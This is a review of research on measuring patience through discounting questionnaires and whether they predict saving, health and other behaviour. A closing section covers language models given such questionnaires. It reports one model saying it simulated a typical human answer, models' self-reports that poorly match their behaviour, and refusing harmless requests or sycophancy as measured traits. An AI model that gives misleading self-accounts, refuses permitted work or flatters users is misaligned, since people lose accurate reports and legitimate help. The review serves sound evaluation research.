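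In a separate experiment with 645 people, those who were sure of their answers and gave the same answers when asked again showed only about a tenth as much of this pattern as the others. Enke and colleagues also strengthened the pattern by making the questions harder. They gave people 25 seconds to answer and wrote amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, so that $40 became (4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12.

A more reliable test of present bias is to push both payments into the future by the same amount. This made people more patient when the delays were real, but the equivalent change had the opposite effect in choices without delays. The size of the effect was also unrelated to how unsure people were. Mistakes therefore don't seem to explain the effect of immediate payment, though they can produce a β below 1 when researchers infer it from how discount rates change with the length of the delay.

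The most important result for prediction is that people's answers with and without delays had a correlation of 0.34. This is higher than nearly all the correlations between discount rates and real behavior in the large surveys, and about as high as the correlation between the same people's answers a year apart in some of the Boston data. Still, the two sets of answers shared only about 12% of their variation. The figure compares individual decisions, each with its own random error, so the underlying tendencies could be more closely related.

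Confusion also affects how people rank on measured patience. In the study by Enke and colleagues, people who were unsure of their answers looked less patient than others when the delay was short and more patient when it was several years. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire uses delays of a week to six months, so confused people are likely to score as impatient on it.

### Predicting for the wrong reason

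If these other influences have nothing to do with a behavior, they only add noise and weaken the correlation. But if they also affect the behavior, they can create a correlation that has nothing to do with patience. Suppose being short of cash has a correlation of 0.3 with impatient answers and −0.5 with credit scores. If nothing else links the two, impatient answers will have a correlation with credit scores of

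0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15

That link is a little stronger than the one Burks and colleagues found among truck drivers, and more than half as strong as the one in Meier and Sprenger's 2007 sample.

Arbitrage could also explain part of the strongest link in the survey by Bartels and colleagues, between patience and paying the credit card in full. One question offered $816 now or $860 in three months, a return of about 22% a year. Someone who owes money on a card that charges more than that has good reason to take the $816, while someone without debt has good reason to wait. But arbitrage can't explain much of the link if most of the other offers were as generous as $5,440 in a year, since everyone with a credit card should wait for that.

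Some field results have survived controls for these explanations:

- **Shortage of cash:** Present bias still predicted card debt in Meier and Sprenger's 2010 study after they controlled for income and available credit. But these controls don't show how urgently someone needed cash that day, and the payday experiment found that such a need makes people look present-biased. The Danish result is stronger evidence, because patience predicted wealth among people with more than a month's income in liquid assets, who had little need of the early payment.
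- **Numeracy:** Patience still predicted retirement savings, and half of the behaviors in the survey by Bartels and colleagues, after controls that included financial literacy. It also still predicted the Swedish children's later earnings after a control for spatial ability, though a test of arithmetic might have weakened that link further.
- **Outcomes that cost money:** Among the truck drivers, discounting predicted smoking after controls that included cognitive ability. Being short of cash is a less obvious explanation here than it is for bad credit, because cigarettes are expensive.

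Nobody seems to have tested whether mistakes in problems without delays, such as the ones Enke and colleagues used, predict saving or debt. If those mistakes predicted saving and debt as accurately as ordinary money choices do, the case that money choices predict them by measuring patience would be much weaker.

Controlling for cash on hand can also remove part of the effect of patience, a problem that controls can cause with the marshmallow test too. Impatient people spend more and run short of cash more often as a result, so the correlation that remains may understate the role of patience.

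## Whether different measures of patience agree

If patience is a single trait, people who wait for a larger sum of money should also tend to wait for a larger meal and to describe themselves as patient. Random error weakens the correlation between any two measures, and Spearman's formula predicts how strong it should still be. If two measures capture exactly the same trait and each has a retest reliability of 0.7, their correlation should be √(0.7 × 0.7), or 0.7. With reliabilities of 0.5, it should be 0.5. A correlation far below the predicted value means that the measures capture at least partly different things.

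### Money, food and drugs

Psychologists usually measure how people discount rewards other than money by adapting the money choice task. In one version, participants imagine a one-inch cube as a bite of their favorite food and choose, for example, between 3 bites now and 10 bites in three hours. According to *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, people discount food, drugs and sex more steeply than money, even when researchers match the rewards in value. One likely reason is that people can keep money or exchange it for something else, but a slice of pizza goes cold. People also discount grocery gift cards less steeply than gift cards for pizza, which buy only one thing.

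People discount food more steeply than money on average, but a single trait could still underlie both, since the people most impatient about food could also be the most impatient about money. The psychologist Amy Odum checked this by reanalyzing earlier studies that asked the same people about more than one reward. People who discounted one reward steeply tended to discount the others steeply too, which Odum considers a sign of a general trait.

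But part of this agreement may come from the shared format. Someone who ignores the delays or finds the trade-offs confusing will probably do so whether the reward is money or pizza. In the experiment by Enke and colleagues, ordinary choices about delayed money correlated at 0.34 with choices that involved no delay. Similar mistakes on similar questions can therefore make two measures agree even if one does not measure patience.

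Measured patience also depends on how much a person likes the reward. In one study, people rated how tempting they found beer, candy and chips, and discounted the more tempting ones more steeply. Beer lovers discounted beer more steeply than candy lovers did.

When the reward is a drug, the patient choice may not be the prudent one, because waiting for a larger amount of heroin means using more heroin. In a study that mixed drug and money rewards, people dependent on cocaine discounted most steeply when they chose between money now and cocaine later, and least steeply when both rewards were money. That pattern is hard to explain if each person has a single discount rate for all rewards.

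If one trait governed all these choices, making someone less impatient about food should also make them less impatient about money. In two experiments, participants who practiced mindful eating (paying close attention to the taste and feel of each bite) afterwards discounted food less steeply, but not money. A program that gave smokers vouchers for cutting down reduced their discounting of cigarettes but not of money, although a similar program reduced both. These treatments may have changed how much people wanted food or cigarettes rather than how patient they were.

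### Health

The idea of a single trait fits choices about health much less well. Researchers typically ask participants to imagine an illness and choose between a milder case soon and a worse one later. Someone who accepts the worse illness to delay it is discounting future health. Story and colleagues report that in most studies 3% to 10% of participants prefer to be ill sooner, apparently because dreading an illness is itself unpleasant. Others care only about how bad the illness is, not when it comes.

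Gretchen Chapman and a colleague asked the same people about money, health and vacations of different lengths. The discount rates for these domains had an average correlation of only 0.25. In 1996, Chapman compared money and health more fairly by choosing outcomes that participants valued equally. The correlations were still weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.28 even when she compared gains with gains and losses with losses.

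Noise is unlikely to explain figures this low. Suppose money and health choices reflect one trait and the money task has a reliability of 0.7. For the correlation between them to be 0.25, the health task would need a reliability of

0.25² / 0.7 ≈ 0.09

so more than 90% of the variation in people's answers about health would have to be noise.

But people's answers about health don't agree well with each other either. Chapman found that discount rates for getting ill were unrelated to discount rates for getting better. The weak correlations between health and money answers may therefore be due less to the money task than to the difficulty of imagining these health choices, since few people ever decide when to be ill.

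### Present bias for money, effort and other rewards

The type of reward also affects present bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies that estimated β (present bias) and δ (steady discounting). After correcting for selective reporting, they found an average β of 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). This means that, on top of steady discounting, a payment loses about 6% of its value when it is no longer immediate, while other rewards lose 25%.

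The results of an earlier meta-analysis are less clear-cut. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) compared 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles. The estimates differed mainly because of the type of reward, but this effect weakened after they corrected for selective reporting.

Present bias should be weaker for money than for work, because people don't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives, but they experience the unpleasantness of work as they do it. In 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had participants divide tedious tasks between two dates and also make choices about money. Participants showed considerably more present bias about work than about money. Those who showed the most present bias about work were also more likely to want a commitment device that would hold them to their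 earlier plan. In the 2025 meta-analysis, present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards that people consume.

The difference between money and food doesn't show up in every study. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, tested 697 low-income high school students in China. When students decided on the day of the earlier reward instead of in advance, they took 7% more money on that day, but only 4.2% more food. This doesn't necessarily mean that money tempted them more, because a second snack on the same day is usually less enjoyable than the first, which gave students a reason to spread the food over both dates however tempted they were. Across students, present bias for money correlated moderately with present bias for food.

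The pooled β of 0.938 may help explain why present bias often predicted little in the financial records. If most people show hardly any present bias about money, careless answers can easily hide the real differences between them. Epper and colleagues suspected this had happened in their Danish wealth study.

### Does matching the reward to the behavior help?

If patience differs between rewards, questions about food should predict eating better than questions about money do, and questions about health should predict health behavior. Studies that compared the two kinds of question don't support this as a general rule:

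| Behavior | Alternative to money | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Body fat | Bites of favorite food | Food |
| Weight, drinking, smoking and grades (Chinese students) | Healthy and unhealthy foods | Money |
| Getting a flu vaccination | A flu-like illness | Money |
| Smoking | Better or worse health | Money |
| General health | Migraine drugs | Money, for most measures |

The body fat result comes from a series of studies described in *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, many of them by one of the paper's authors. In the first, people in the top quarter for body fat discounted food more steeply than people in the bottom quarter, but the two groups discounted money equally. Later studies also found a link with food and none with money. Liking food may explain some of the link, since people discount tempting foods more steeply. The two tasks can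 also differ in the length of the waits. The food questions involve waits of up to 20 hours, while the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which at least one study from this group used, involves waits of a week to six months. A money task with waits of a few hours would be a fairer comparison.

In the working paper on the Chinese students, Cheung and colleagues report that choices about money predicted body mass index, alcohol use, smoking and school performance better than choices about food did. The abstract of the published 2022 version of *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* reports only that both kinds of choice predicted behaviors such as drinking and academic performance. Neither version suggests that food choices were the better predictor, even though body mass index is the outcome food choices should predict best.

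In the vaccination study, people who did not discount a delayed parking fine were more likely to accept a free flu shot. But how much participants discounted a flu-like illness had no relation to whether they accepted the shot. A lack of variation in the illness answers can't explain this, because the share of participants who did not significantly discount was similar for the illness (85%) and the fine (83%).

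Story and colleagues found only three other studies that compared health discounting with health behavior. In one, smokers discounted money significantly more steeply than people who had never smoked, but the difference for health was small and not significant. In another, neither money discounting nor health discounting was related to smoking. In the third, people with a history of heroin or cocaine use discounted health, money and freedom from jail more steeply than controls did. Health discounting thus seems somewhat related to behavior, but less so than money discounting.

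Choices about money may be more useful than choices about a more relevant outcome, such as illness, because people make similar money decisions all the time. Most people know what they would do with $55, but few have had to choose between a mild illness now and a severe one later.

Even a very short test can predict food purchases. In *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2023) combined a paid two-question measure of time preferences with records from a field experiment on grocery shopping, and found that present bias strongly predicted food choice. BFI's *Time Preferences and Food Choice* (2023), a research brief from the University of Chicago, adds that patient shoppers bought and ate more fruit and vegetables. They also ate more closely in line with what they had bought, which suggests that they planned better. Grocery shopping may depend on present bias more than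 body weight does, because it is a frequent choice about what to eat soon, while body weight reflects years of eating as well as genes and illness. But showing that matching the measure to the behavior improves prediction would require comparing two measures on the same shoppers.

Patience might also be expected to predict environmental behavior, because protecting the environment requires sacrifices now and many of the benefits come decades later. In *Do risk, time, and social preferences predict sustainable behavior?*, Nichols, Matt-Navarro and colleagues (2026) pooled 299 effects from 39 papers on patience, attitudes to risk and concern for others. They found limited evidence that these preferences predict environmental behavior, and the link was significant only when researchers had measured preferences in the field instead of in a laboratory.

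Patience did predict donations of money to environmental causes. This fits the idea that choices about money best predict other choices about money, although donors give up money to benefit other people and not just their own future. Nichols and colleagues also found that measures of concern for others predicted behavior better when the questions described real environmental consequences. This supports matching the question to the behavior when measuring generosity, but it doesn't show whether matching helps when measuring patience.

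### Paid and hypothetical choices

A simpler test is to change the format and keep the reward the same. The smallest change is to make the choices hypothetical instead of paying people for them. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2023) report in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* that paid and hypothetical choices give the same results in the laboratory, in the field and online. This agrees with the two meta-analyses that Cheung cites.

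Even if the averages are equal, the rankings may differ. If half the participants were more patient when the money was real and half were less patient, the average could stay the same while the ranking changed. Testing this requires asking the same people about both real and hypothetical money.

In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (2026), Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues checked the Global Preference Survey, a widely used questionnaire by Armin Falk and colleagues, with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. The survey measures patience with two items. One is a series of hypothetical choices between money today and money in 12 months, where each choice depends on the previous answers. The other is a self-rating of how willing a person is to give up something today to benefit in the future. The choices count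 for 71% of the score and the self-rating for 29%.

Falk and colleagues had developed these items in Germany, starting from 188 survey questions that they compared with students' paid choices. Kosfeld and colleagues repeated the procedure. Students made paid choices in one session and answered the survey questions about patience in another, a week apart. The table shows how well the two items predicted paid choices when both were in the same regression, with all measures standardized:

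| Country | Hypothetical choices | Self-rating | Variation in paid choices explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (original study) | 0.44 | 0.18 | 30% |
| United States | 0.37 | 0.24 | 28% |
| China | 0.41 | 0.12 | 23% |
| Iran | 0.19 | 0.21 | 12% |
| Colombia | 0.30 | 0.07 (not significant) | 11% |
| Kenya | 0.19 | 0.06 (not significant) | 4% |

In Germany, the United States and China, hypothetical choices matched paid ones about as well as could be expected. Even when Meier and Sprenger repeated the same paid choices in Boston after a year, the correlation for the row at which people began to wait was only 0.43. Agreement was much weaker in Kenya and Iran. The answers there may have been noisy, or some students may have doubted that the laboratory would pay them a year later, which would affect only the paid choices.

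Paying people also didn't improve predictions. Kosfeld and colleagues asked the students whether they saved money, and their answers were related almost identically to paid and hypothetical choices. Some reviewers see more value in real payments. Tang and colleagues noted that obesity studies with at least some real payments were more likely to find a link with discounting. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* questions whether the payments were responsible, because direct comparisons have found no difference between real and hypothetical rewards.

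### Self-ratings and choices

Self-ratings of patience agree much less with paid choices. In the pooled data of Kosfeld and colleagues, people's self-rated willingness to give something up today correlated at 0.28 with those choices, well below the 0.5 to 0.7 expected of two measures of one trait.

Students in a laboratory may also agree with themselves more than most people do. Epper, Fehr and colleagues, in *Experimental Validation of Common Patience Survey Measures*, tried out 26 survey questions on 164 Danes and then gave eight of them to a representative sample of 14,191. They compared the answers with allocations of money between two future dates, for which participants had a 1-in-100 chance of being paid. Depending on the condition, each allocation involved about $39 or about $1,176. The table gives the correlations with patience in the small-sum and large-sum conditions, with every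 question scored so that a positive number means agreement:

| Survey question | Pilot (164 people) | Main sample (14,191 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to give up something today for a future benefit | 0.22 and 0.33 | 0.13 and 0.14 |
| Better to save for the future than buy a car or smartphone | 0.26 and 0.22 | 0.11 and 0.11 |
| Better to spend money while you have it (reversed) | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.15 and 0.15 |
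| Good at self-control | 0.07 and 0.00 | 0.14 and 0.13 |
| Prefers a job with low pay now and high pay later | 0.19 and 0.25 | −0.01 and 0.06 |
| Tends to postpone necessary tasks (reversed) | 0.11 and 0.04 | not asked |

No question in the main sample had a correlation much above 0.15. The correlations for the best questions from the pilot fell by about half or more, probably because some had done well by chance in the small sample. Chance may also have inflated the results of the original German validation, where the items did better than in any of the five later countries.

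The job question, which comes from the 1973 Danish survey, had almost no relation to paid choices in the main sample. This strengthens the suspicion that it measures ambition more than patience. It may have measured patience better in 1973, when the respondents had their careers ahead of them.

*Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025) is the most critical study of self-ratings and combines eight datasets with about 13,000 participants. (This is Jonathan Chapman, not the Gretchen Chapman of the health studies.) In a representative sample of 1,950 Americans, the correlation between self-rated impatience and paid choices was −0.03 after correction for noise. The correction made little difference because noise accounted for only 16% of the variation in the paid choices and 13% in the self-rating.

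However, their self-rating was not the one from Kosfeld's study. It measured procrastination, by asking people to rate how much they tend to postpone things even when it would be better to do them right away. The correlation was only 0.08 in Falk and colleagues' own German data, and a similar question was among the weaker ones in the Danish pilot. Procrastination mostly concerns effort, and present bias is stronger for effort than for money, so there was little reason to expect a close match. The result shows that self-reported procrastination barely predicts how someone will choose between sums of money, but it doesn't show that every self-rating of patience fails.

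Chapman and colleagues also found that self-rated procrastination correlated more strongly with other paid choices than with those about patience. The correlation was 0.11 with how much people gave to a stranger and 0.12 with how much they entrusted to one.

Rating one's own patience is also hard. Chapman and colleagues compare it to an optometrist asking patients to rate their eyesight from 0 to 10 instead of having them read letters. Patients would have to decide what a 7 means and whom to compare themselves with. Many people fall back on 0, 5 or 10, and those with low scores on cognitive tests do so most often. Since cognitive ability is also related to income and education, this habit could make self-ratings correlate with life outcomes for reasons unrelated to patience.

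Kosfeld and colleagues looked for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. Paid and hypothetical choices about patience always fell into the same group, while self-ratings fell into others. Choices about patience also grouped with choices about risk. This could mean that patience and risk-taking are related, or that people answered the two tasks similarly because both used similar lists of choices. In either case, a self-rating is a poor substitute for a money choice task.

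When a money choice task and a person's rating of their own patience disagree, the self-rating may be more accurate. Chapman and colleagues treat paid choices as the standard, but a shortage of cash or trouble with arithmetic can distort those choices.

### Which format predicts behavior better

A questionnaire designer might assume that if a self-rating correlates with paid choices, and paid choices correlate with saving, the self-rating will predict saving for the same reason. Chapman and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. Let a be the correlation between the self-rating and the choices, and b the correlation between the choices and a behavior. The correlation between the self-rating and the behavior can then be anywhere in the range

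ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.22, the range is −0.22 to 0.63, so a self-rating that agrees closely with choices could still have the opposite relationship with the behavior. In the pooled data from students in six countries (the five new ones and Germany), a is 0.28, which hardly narrows the range.

The saving data of Kosfeld and colleagues show how much this matters in practice. They report regression coefficients, which convert to approximate correlations with whether students saved money:

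| Measure | Approximate correlation with saving |
|---|---|
| Paid choices | 0.08 |
| Hypothetical choices | 0.08 |
| Self-rated willingness to give up something today | 0.11 |
| "I try hard to always have some extra money" for unexpected expenses | 0.3 |

The general self-rating predicted saving slightly better than choices did. If it predicted saving only through what it shares with paid choices, its correlation with saving would have been about 0.28 × 0.08, or 0.02, so most of the link must come from something the choices don't measure. The last item predicted saving far better than the others, which is unsurprising because trying to have extra money is close to a description of saving.

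Kosfeld and colleagues also compared self-ratings with paid choices for other preferences, and the self-ratings generally predicted self-reported behavior better. For example, people's self-rated willingness to take risks predicted whether they smoked or invested in securities, while paid choices about risk predicted neither. In the survey by Bartels and colleagues, impulsiveness questionnaires also predicted behavior better than money choices did.

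The self-ratings may be better measures, because people rating their own patience can draw on years of experience instead of a few choices about hypothetical sums. But a self-rating and a self-reported habit could also agree because the same person describes both in the same way. Researchers use the term "response styles" for tendencies such as agreeing with whatever a survey asks, choosing high numbers, or trying to seem disciplined.

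Even a modest response style can produce correlations as large as those in this research. Suppose it accounts for 10% of the variation in people's self-ratings and 10% of the variation in the habits they report. If nothing else connects the two, their correlation will be

√(0.10 × 0.10) = 0.10

which is about the size of the link between self-rated patience and saving.

Some of Chapman and colleagues' results seem to reflect a response style, a tendency to say yes. Americans who rated themselves as willing to take risks were more likely to report smoking and binge drinking, as expected, but also exercising, eating five portions of fruit and vegetables a day, and going to community meetings. People who said they postponed things reported more binge drinking and less exercise, as expected, but also more work on political campaigns and more contact with government officials. A tendency to say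 yes is a simpler explanation for these results, although procrastinators may really be more politically active. That tendency would not explain why procrastinators reported less exercise, so it can't explain all the results.

This problem affects money choices less because people don't have to agree with a statement or rate themselves on a scale where one end is more flattering. They can still guess that waiting is the respectable answer and choose it, especially when the payments are hypothetical.

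Recorded behavior is a better comparison because response style can't affect it. The trainee truck drivers' outcomes came mostly from company records, and their money choices predicted behavior better than their self-ratings did. Studies that use self-reported behavior usually find the reverse. But the truckers' self-rating was not really about waiting, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the records. Asking people the Global Preference Survey's question and then checking their bank balances would separate the two explanations.

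## Discounting questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have begun to give discounting questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can answer the 27 items of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, and its answers produce a discount rate, k, on the same scale as a person's. But a model has no rent to pay and does not live through the 61 days before a $75 payment, so it is unclear what the score measures. If the score predicts anything, it should predict behavior such as whether a model advises users to save or cuts corners on a long programming job.

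### Scores on the Monetary Choice Questionnaire

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the questionnaire to Claude and Gemini, without specifying the versions, and to two small models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They compared the scores with those of the heroin addicts and controls in the 1999 study:

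| Respondent | k | Choices that fit this k |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 85% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% |
| Heroin addicts | 0.025 | 94% |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B discount the future about one-eighth as steeply as the human controls. A delayed reward would lose half its value in about 625 days for these models and 77 days for the controls. The gap is smaller when the models are compared with the participants in the study by Chabris and colleagues, whose median k values of 0.006 to 0.007 were about four times the models' score.

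The three models could differ in patience despite their identical scores, because the questionnaire's scale is coarse. A score of 0.0016 means only that each model switched to the later money somewhere between the rows with k values of 0.001 and 0.0025. Their individual answers may also have differed. A fit of 93% means that two of the 27 answers contradicted the score, and these could be on different items for each model.

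The scores might not reflect the delays, because the questionnaire's items with a higher k also offer a larger percentage gain. The gain is below 14% for every item with a k of 0.001 or less, and at least 20% for all the others. A respondent that ignored the dates and chose the later reward whenever it was more than 15% larger would therefore answer with perfect consistency and score 0.0016.

The Qwen scores also depend on a persona, a character the model is told to play. Even in the ordinary condition, the model was told to play a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The heroin persona copied the typical addict in the 1999 study, aged 36 with about eight years of heroin use and now in treatment. It multiplied k by about 1.6 in both models, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues consider close to the twofold difference between the addicts and controls. But on such a coarse scale,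 a couple of changed answers could produce that rise. Repeating the test would not show whether they did, because the researchers set the Qwen models to give the same answer to the same question every time.

### A finer search for the switching point

To get around the coarse scale, Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the immediate amount and the delay in each item but varied the later amount until the model's choice flipped. They tried later amounts of up to 20 times the immediate one. For example, a model that starts to wait 61 days instead of taking $55 once the later payment reaches $110 has a k of (110/55 − 1) / 61, or about 0.016. The researchers ran this search only on the two Qwen models, with and without asking them to write out their reasoning first:

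| Model and persona | Items with a flip, direct answer | Median k at the flip | Items with a flip, after reasoning | Median k at the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 24 of 27 | 0.033 | 3 of 27 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 13 of 27 | 0.012 |

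With the ordinary persona and direct answers, Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018, which is seven times its questionnaire score and slightly more impatient than the human controls. Its k on individual items went as high as 0.657, although every item would give about the same k if one discount rate governed all its choices. The higher median is compatible with the questionnaire score because each questionnaire item records only whether the respondent takes the money now or waits. For example, one item offers $31 today or $85 in a week. A model that would wait for any amount above $70 has a k of about 0.18 on that item, but it gives the same answer as a model with a k of 0.001.

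Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these models lack the stable preferences people have. The variation between items supports the claim that the models' preferences are unstable. But the human figures come from the ordinary questionnaire, on which the models were almost as consistent as people, and the 1999 participants did not go through the finer search.

The researchers also count an item without a flip as extreme impatience, which is only sometimes right. After writing out its reasoning, Qwen3-4B turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, because it might need the money immediately. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned as a heroin user, 14 of the 27 items had no flip. It chose the later money on 22 of the 27 original items, so at most five of those 14 can be refusals to wait for any amount. On the others, it probably chose to wait even when it gained nothing by waiting, as it did when the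 choice was $54 today or $54 in 117 days.

In that condition Qwen3-8B wrote about recovery and learning to delay gratification, so the persona made it act like an ideal patient instead of like the addicts in the 1999 study. Reasoning made Qwen3-4B choose the immediate money more often and made Qwen3-8B more responsive to the amounts. Sometimes the reasoning had no visible connection to the choice. Qwen3-4B gave almost the same argument for taking $47 today whether the later payment was $924 or $925, but took the $47 in one case and chose the later payment in the other.

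### Imitating a typical human answer

Answers may be this unstable because models are predicting what a person would say. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-reasoner, on an eight-item price list. Each question offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents in question 1 to 13 cents in question 8. The model had to name the first question in which it would choose the later payment.

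The researchers then asked some of the models to explain their answers. DeepSeek, which had switched at question 7, where the sooner payment was 14 cents, identified the task as a standard test of discount rates. It mentioned the research of David Laibson (a coauthor of the 2008 study) and wrote that it had looked for a believable switching point: "I simulated what a likely human response would be." When the researchers repeated the task, it switched at question 5 and wrote that both answers were within the normal human range. Qwen3 switched at question 5 and then at question 4, and gave a similar explanation. Gemini switched at question 6 and called its answer an illustration of how people typically respond.

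These small changes correspond to large differences in k. Both payments are in the future, so a model that is indifferent at question 7 has a k that solves

14 / (1 + 7k) = 20 / (1 + 28k)

which gives about 0.024. Switching at question 7 therefore implies a k between 0.018 and 0.024, just below the heroin addicts' score, while switching at question 5 implies 0.009 to 0.013, close to that of the controls. Gemini's switch at question 6 implies 0.013 to 0.018, about ten times its score on the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. The versions of Gemini may differ, and people also discount small sums more steeply than large ones, so a model that imitates people might do the same.

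DeepSeek's explanation is plausible, since its training text probably includes many descriptions of such experiments. But the explanation is also a self-report, and it puts the increase from 14 to 20 cents at about 30%, when it is actually 43%. Imitation also doesn't explain the scores on the Monetary Choice Questionnaire very well, because a model imitating a typical human answer should have scored around 0.006 to 0.013 instead of 0.0016.

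Mazyaki and colleagues also told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their answers by almost the maximum that the task allows. The other ten changed much less, and GPT-4o tended to become more impatient when told to think of the future. Telling models that they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference. The researchers treat a large change as a strength, because an assistant should adapt to its user. But the fact that one sentence of instructions can change some models' scores this much is also a reason not to treat a score as a fixed trait.

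### Choices without an orderly pattern

A discount rate describes someone's choices only if they ask for more money to wait longer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this in several small and medium-sized models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo3-7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The models made choices such as $11 today or $25 in seven days, with delays of up to 180 days. For each model, the researchers estimated how the probability of waiting depends on the delay and on the percentage gain. In their equation, a model is equally likely to choose either payment when

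b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × gain = 0

so the gain it requires is

gain = −(b₀ + b₁ × delay) / b₂

Waiting should become less likely as the delay grows (a negative b₁) and more likely as the gain grows (a positive b₂). If so, the gain required for waiting rises with the delay.

Most of the models did not require a larger gain for a longer wait. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, though turning its reasoning mode on or off changed the gains it required. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B required a smaller gain for a longer wait, the opposite of discounting. This makes its questionnaire score especially hard to interpret, because the score can look consistent even if a model ignores the dates.

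Larger models may choose more consistently. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between investments that paid $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and usually told them when the money was needed. If it was needed in one to five years, only the smaller investment could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Qwen model, chose the ten-year investment about half the time. Swapping the order of the options reversed at least 94% of its answers. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

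This test measures reasoning about deadlines rather than patience, since the right answer doesn't depend on how much a model values the future. But it suggests that the disorder in Tak and colleagues' results may be partly a weakness of small models. Without a deadline, even Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gave the same answer in either order 92% of the time, so its choices are not disorderly in every setting.

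### Self-reports and behavior on other traits

Nobody seems to have checked whether a model that gives patient answers about money also behaves patiently. Researchers have compared models' self-reports with their behavior only for other traits and values, such as verbosity, caution, sycophancy and honesty.

The largest of these comparisons is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). Earlier researchers had mostly given models personality tests designed for people, so a poor match with behavior might only mean that human traits don't suit models. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.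 The models also replied to 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same traits.

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings would have limited the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait, so it explains little of why they were so low. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. Guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably, had a correlation of −0.14. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded.

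Models' self-report scores correlated at 0.965 or higher between repetitions, a stronger correlation than any of the human discounting measures showed between sessions. So a questionnaire can give almost the same result every time and still be of little use for predicting what a model does.

Researchers also need to choose carefully who rates the behavior. For responsiveness, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who used only the cheaper automated ratings would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive, since it comes from one barely significant test.

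### When self-reports do predict behavior

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found that questionnaires predicted behavior better under some conditions. They tested 11 models on risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. One questionnaire measured the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits. The other asked about attitudes and intentions toward the specific behavior, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards. The models did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one.

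Kocielnik and colleagues did not compare models with one another, as Contreras did. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and instructions, and checked whether its behavior changed along with its self-reports. The table shows the average correlations for the specific questionnaire:

| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
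| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Each row uses one scale of the questionnaire. When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled all its scales and left out implicit bias, the correlation within the same conversation was 0.40, within the range usually found between people's intentions and their behavior. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing in either setting. For implicit bias the correlation was negative: models gave more stereotyped answers under the settings where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes.

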